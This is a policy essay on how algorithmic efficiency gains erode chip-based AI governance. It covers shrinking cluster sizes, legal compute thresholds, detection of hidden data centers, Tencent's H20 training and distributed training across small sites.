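Training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute every year, so a regime that limits chips has to control smaller and smaller clusters to prevent the same danger. At recent rates, a model that takes 32,000 H100s to train in 2026 would take about 900 in 2028. Other governments would probably notice a secret site with 32,000 chips, but 900 would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Chip limits should restrain the biggest developers for longer, because they still gain from every chip they add.

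### Six times less compute each year

Developers get more out of each chip by improving the design of their models, choosing better training data and wasting fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, and often measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed score. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

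Language models have improved much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Models built years apart are hard to compare because a test that challenged the old ones is usually trivial for the new ones. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale. Its formula predicts a model's score from the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50 percent. Researchers can then compare how much compute old and new models needed to reach the same level.

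The scale reduces capability to one number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. The computing power needed to train a model to do mathematics could fall faster or more slowly than the computing power needed to train one to design a pathogen.

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. Over 90 days each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the run takes about 32,000 chips. The table shows what happens if efficiency then improves sixfold twice.

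| | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| After one sixfold gain | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| After two sixfold gains | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 220 |

The assumptions are fairly cautious. The earlier figures for hidden clusters were based on each chip running at half its peak 8-bit speed, and at that speed the 90-day run would now take only about 13,000 chips.

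The pace of efficiency gains could also change. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported that METR, an independent research group that tests advanced models, had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check much of this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the estimated sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold. The next table compares that pessimistic case with the sixfold estimate and a slower rate for the 90-day run.

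| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until the run needs fewer than 10,000 H100s | Fewer than 1,000 | Fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 13 months | 38 months | 63 months |
| Sixfold | 8 months | 23 months | 39 months |
| 36-fold | 4 months | 12 months | 19 months |

Small developers may not get the full benefit, though. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the past gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed a minor share. A secret developer with 900 chips might therefore fall well short of two sixfold gains.

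### Leading models below the legal threshold

Some leading models already take less compute to train than the thresholds in current law. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published internal data on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

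California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models they cover, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single training run. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

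David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would raise costs for smaller developers and give the richest companies an advantage. He puts the leading models near 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His worry about small companies is reasonable, and the lower threshold would also soon be out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, progress would offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months.

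Anthropic's disclosure also alarmed people who want an international agreement. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for plans that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He added that the effect on an agreement depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He is right, but nobody has published a reliable figure for that amount.

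Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. A company can therefore need an enormous number of chips even if its final training run is fairly small.

### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens to enforcement as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems:

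- stopping forbidden work in facilities that inspectors already monitor
- getting every new chip into a monitored facility
- finding existing chips that their owners have hidden

Inspectors should be able to manage the monitored facilities, because they can cut the power as a last resort. Concentration makes new chips easier to control, because a registry can track them from the few factories that make them, and governments could halt production if they lost track. Both tasks become more expensive as the threshold falls, but they remain possible because inspectors deal with chips one by one.

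Concentration is much less help in finding chips that left the factory before such a registry existed, including those already smuggled into China. A regime would have to look for these even if every fab cooperated.

If inspectors keep track of all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. But any chips they miss become more dangerous with time. Suppose a tenth of a hidden cluster breaks down each year while algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold. After a year, the surviving chips could do 5.4 times as much work as the original cluster (0.9 × 6), assuming the owner learns the new methods.

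Data centers become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this mainly to the cooling equipment, the easiest part of a data center to recognize from above.

| Hidden cluster | Power | Visible equipment | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
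| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Electricity records have the same weakness. They can narrow the search for an AI cluster that uses 10 megawatts around the clock, because only large customers such as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use that much. They are much less help in finding a cluster of 100 chips, because millions of mid-size businesses each draw about as much power.

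The evidence for the estimate of 10,000 is thin because it comes from one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but warn that owners who actively hide their clusters may be able to conceal larger ones. They therefore cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They do not cover gaming graphics cards or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

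The limit also depends more on power than on the number of chips. If a new generation of chips did twice as much computing per watt, a 10-megawatt building would hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, and its owner would be no easier to catch.

Even so, the estimate is useful to compare with the training example. A 90-day run with 32,000 chips is well above the detection limit, but one sixfold gain would reduce the number of chips needed to well below it. A developer willing to spend a year on the same training could already stay under the limit by using 7,900 chips.

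### Tencent's H20s

The best-known argument that hardware controls are futile is *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), from the University of California, Berkeley. The paper examines Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, the weaker chip that US rules still allowed it to buy. The model outscored leading openly available models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests.

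Tencent made up for the weaker chips with software. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, so it needs fewer operations than its size suggests. Tencent also did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100. It split the model across many chips and let them exchange data without going through each server's main processor. The H20 also has more memory than a typical H100, with 96 gigabytes compared to 80.

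Gupta and colleagues expect the cycle to repeat. The US government lowers the performance limit, Nvidia designs a chip just below it, and Chinese engineers find ways to use that chip well.

Users can remove some hardware limits too. Nvidia's software stops its RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly, although the hardware can do so. In June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp released altered software that lifted the restriction. The cap on connection speed in Belfield's plan would have to be built into the chip's circuits to survive such tampering.

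Hunyuan-Large is good evidence against controls that depend on the speed of each chip, but weaker evidence against a safety regime, which would count H20s along with faster chips. Tencent also needed a data center with eight chips per server and specialized high-speed networking. Using H20s was probably expensive too. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance. The Institute for Security and Technology's estimate for the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, implies a figure closer to one sixth. On that estimate, Tencent would have needed about six times as many chips to do the same computation.

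### One training run in many buildings

A developer could also avoid detection by dividing a cluster among sites that are each too small to notice. This used to be impractical because the chips in a training run had to share their results after every step. Newer methods let each site train longer between exchanges. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, although the test models were tiny by current standards.

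Exchanging updates less often reduces the time chips sit idle, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each. A full update is then 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle more than 99 percent of the time. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, the chips work for 83 minutes between transfers and are idle about a quarter of the time. A connection ten times as fast reduces the idle time to about 3 percent.

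A developer with 32 sites of 1,000 H100s each could complete the 10²⁶ run in just over 90 days, and each site would be far too small for satellites to identify reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten list this kind of low-bandwidth training among the trends that make a threshold harder to maintain.

However, splitting the cluster requires 32 buildings, 32 power supplies and more staff, any of whom might reveal the project. Regular transfers of hundreds of gigabytes between supposedly unrelated businesses could also attract attention. The developer still has to obtain 32,000 chips. Distributed training avoids rules that apply only to large buildings, but chips already covered by a registry remain covered wherever they are.

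### What more chips still buy

Efficiency gains also help the developers with the most chips. If everyone learns to train with a sixth of the compute, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps that tenfold advantage. At a sixfold yearly gain, the rival would need about 15 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would have advanced further by then. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about 31 months. Chip limits can therefore keep a country behind the frontier for as long as they hold, but they only delay when it reaches any fixed level of ability.

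The delay could be longer for a secret project because someone has to discover the better methods, and the leading companies do this partly by running large numbers of experiments, which takes chips. A small hidden team would have to steal those methods, copy published ones or find its own more slowly. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If inspectors had missed some clusters, publication would give their owners the methods they lacked.

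Using AI on a large scale takes chips too. Suppose each chip can run ten copies of a model at a useful speed. A hidden cluster of 900 chips runs 9,000 copies, while a company with a million chips runs ten million. Nine thousand copies could not automate much of an economy or match the research output of the largest developers, but they would be plenty for a cyberattack, and a terrorist who wanted help making a pathogen might need only one. Limits on chips are therefore much better suited to dangers that grow with the amount of AI in use than to dangers a single copy could cause.

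### Which rules would last, and for how long

The rules for new chips and large, declared data centers will last longest. The registry should work as long as a few companies make nearly all AI chips, which in Ansari's scenarios ends between 2032 and 2036. Inspectors can keep visiting the large data centers as long as leading developers need those centers, regardless of the size of individual training runs.

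In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what all their chips are doing and limit the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and the company uses 51 percent to serve customers. Dean and Larsen think that determined cheating would defeat simple logging, but that extra audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. The rule could therefore slow a company's research overall but still leave it able to train a forbidden model.

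Preventing everyone in the world from training a model of a given ability is much harder. The time available depends on how much compute that ability takes at the start:

| Compute needed in December 2026 | H100s for a 90-day run | When the run falls below 10,000 H100s, at a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | August 2027 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | Late 2028 |
| 10²⁸ | 3.2 million | Early 2030 |

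These dates do not include the effects of concealment or longer runs, which would make them earlier. Slower progress or better detection would make them later. A regime could keep lowering its threshold to cover the same ability, but each reduction would bring in more universities and ordinary businesses, giving inspectors more small sites to check.

Operating licences and other controls built into chips would probably arrive too late to restrict abilities that AI already has. On Ansari's schedule, they would become widespread in mid-2032 at the earliest. If training efficiency improved sixfold every year until then, two H100s could complete in 90 days a training run that takes 32,000 H100s in 2026. The trend may well slow before then, but it would have to slow enormously for licences to keep 2026-level models out of reach. Licences could still govern the much larger clusters behind the most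 capable models of 2032.

Governments could also limit what a model can do, even if it took few chips to train. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replies that this measure misses everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic would add tests of finished models and place independent evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators need a company's cooperation more than its chip records, and they can test only models from known developers.
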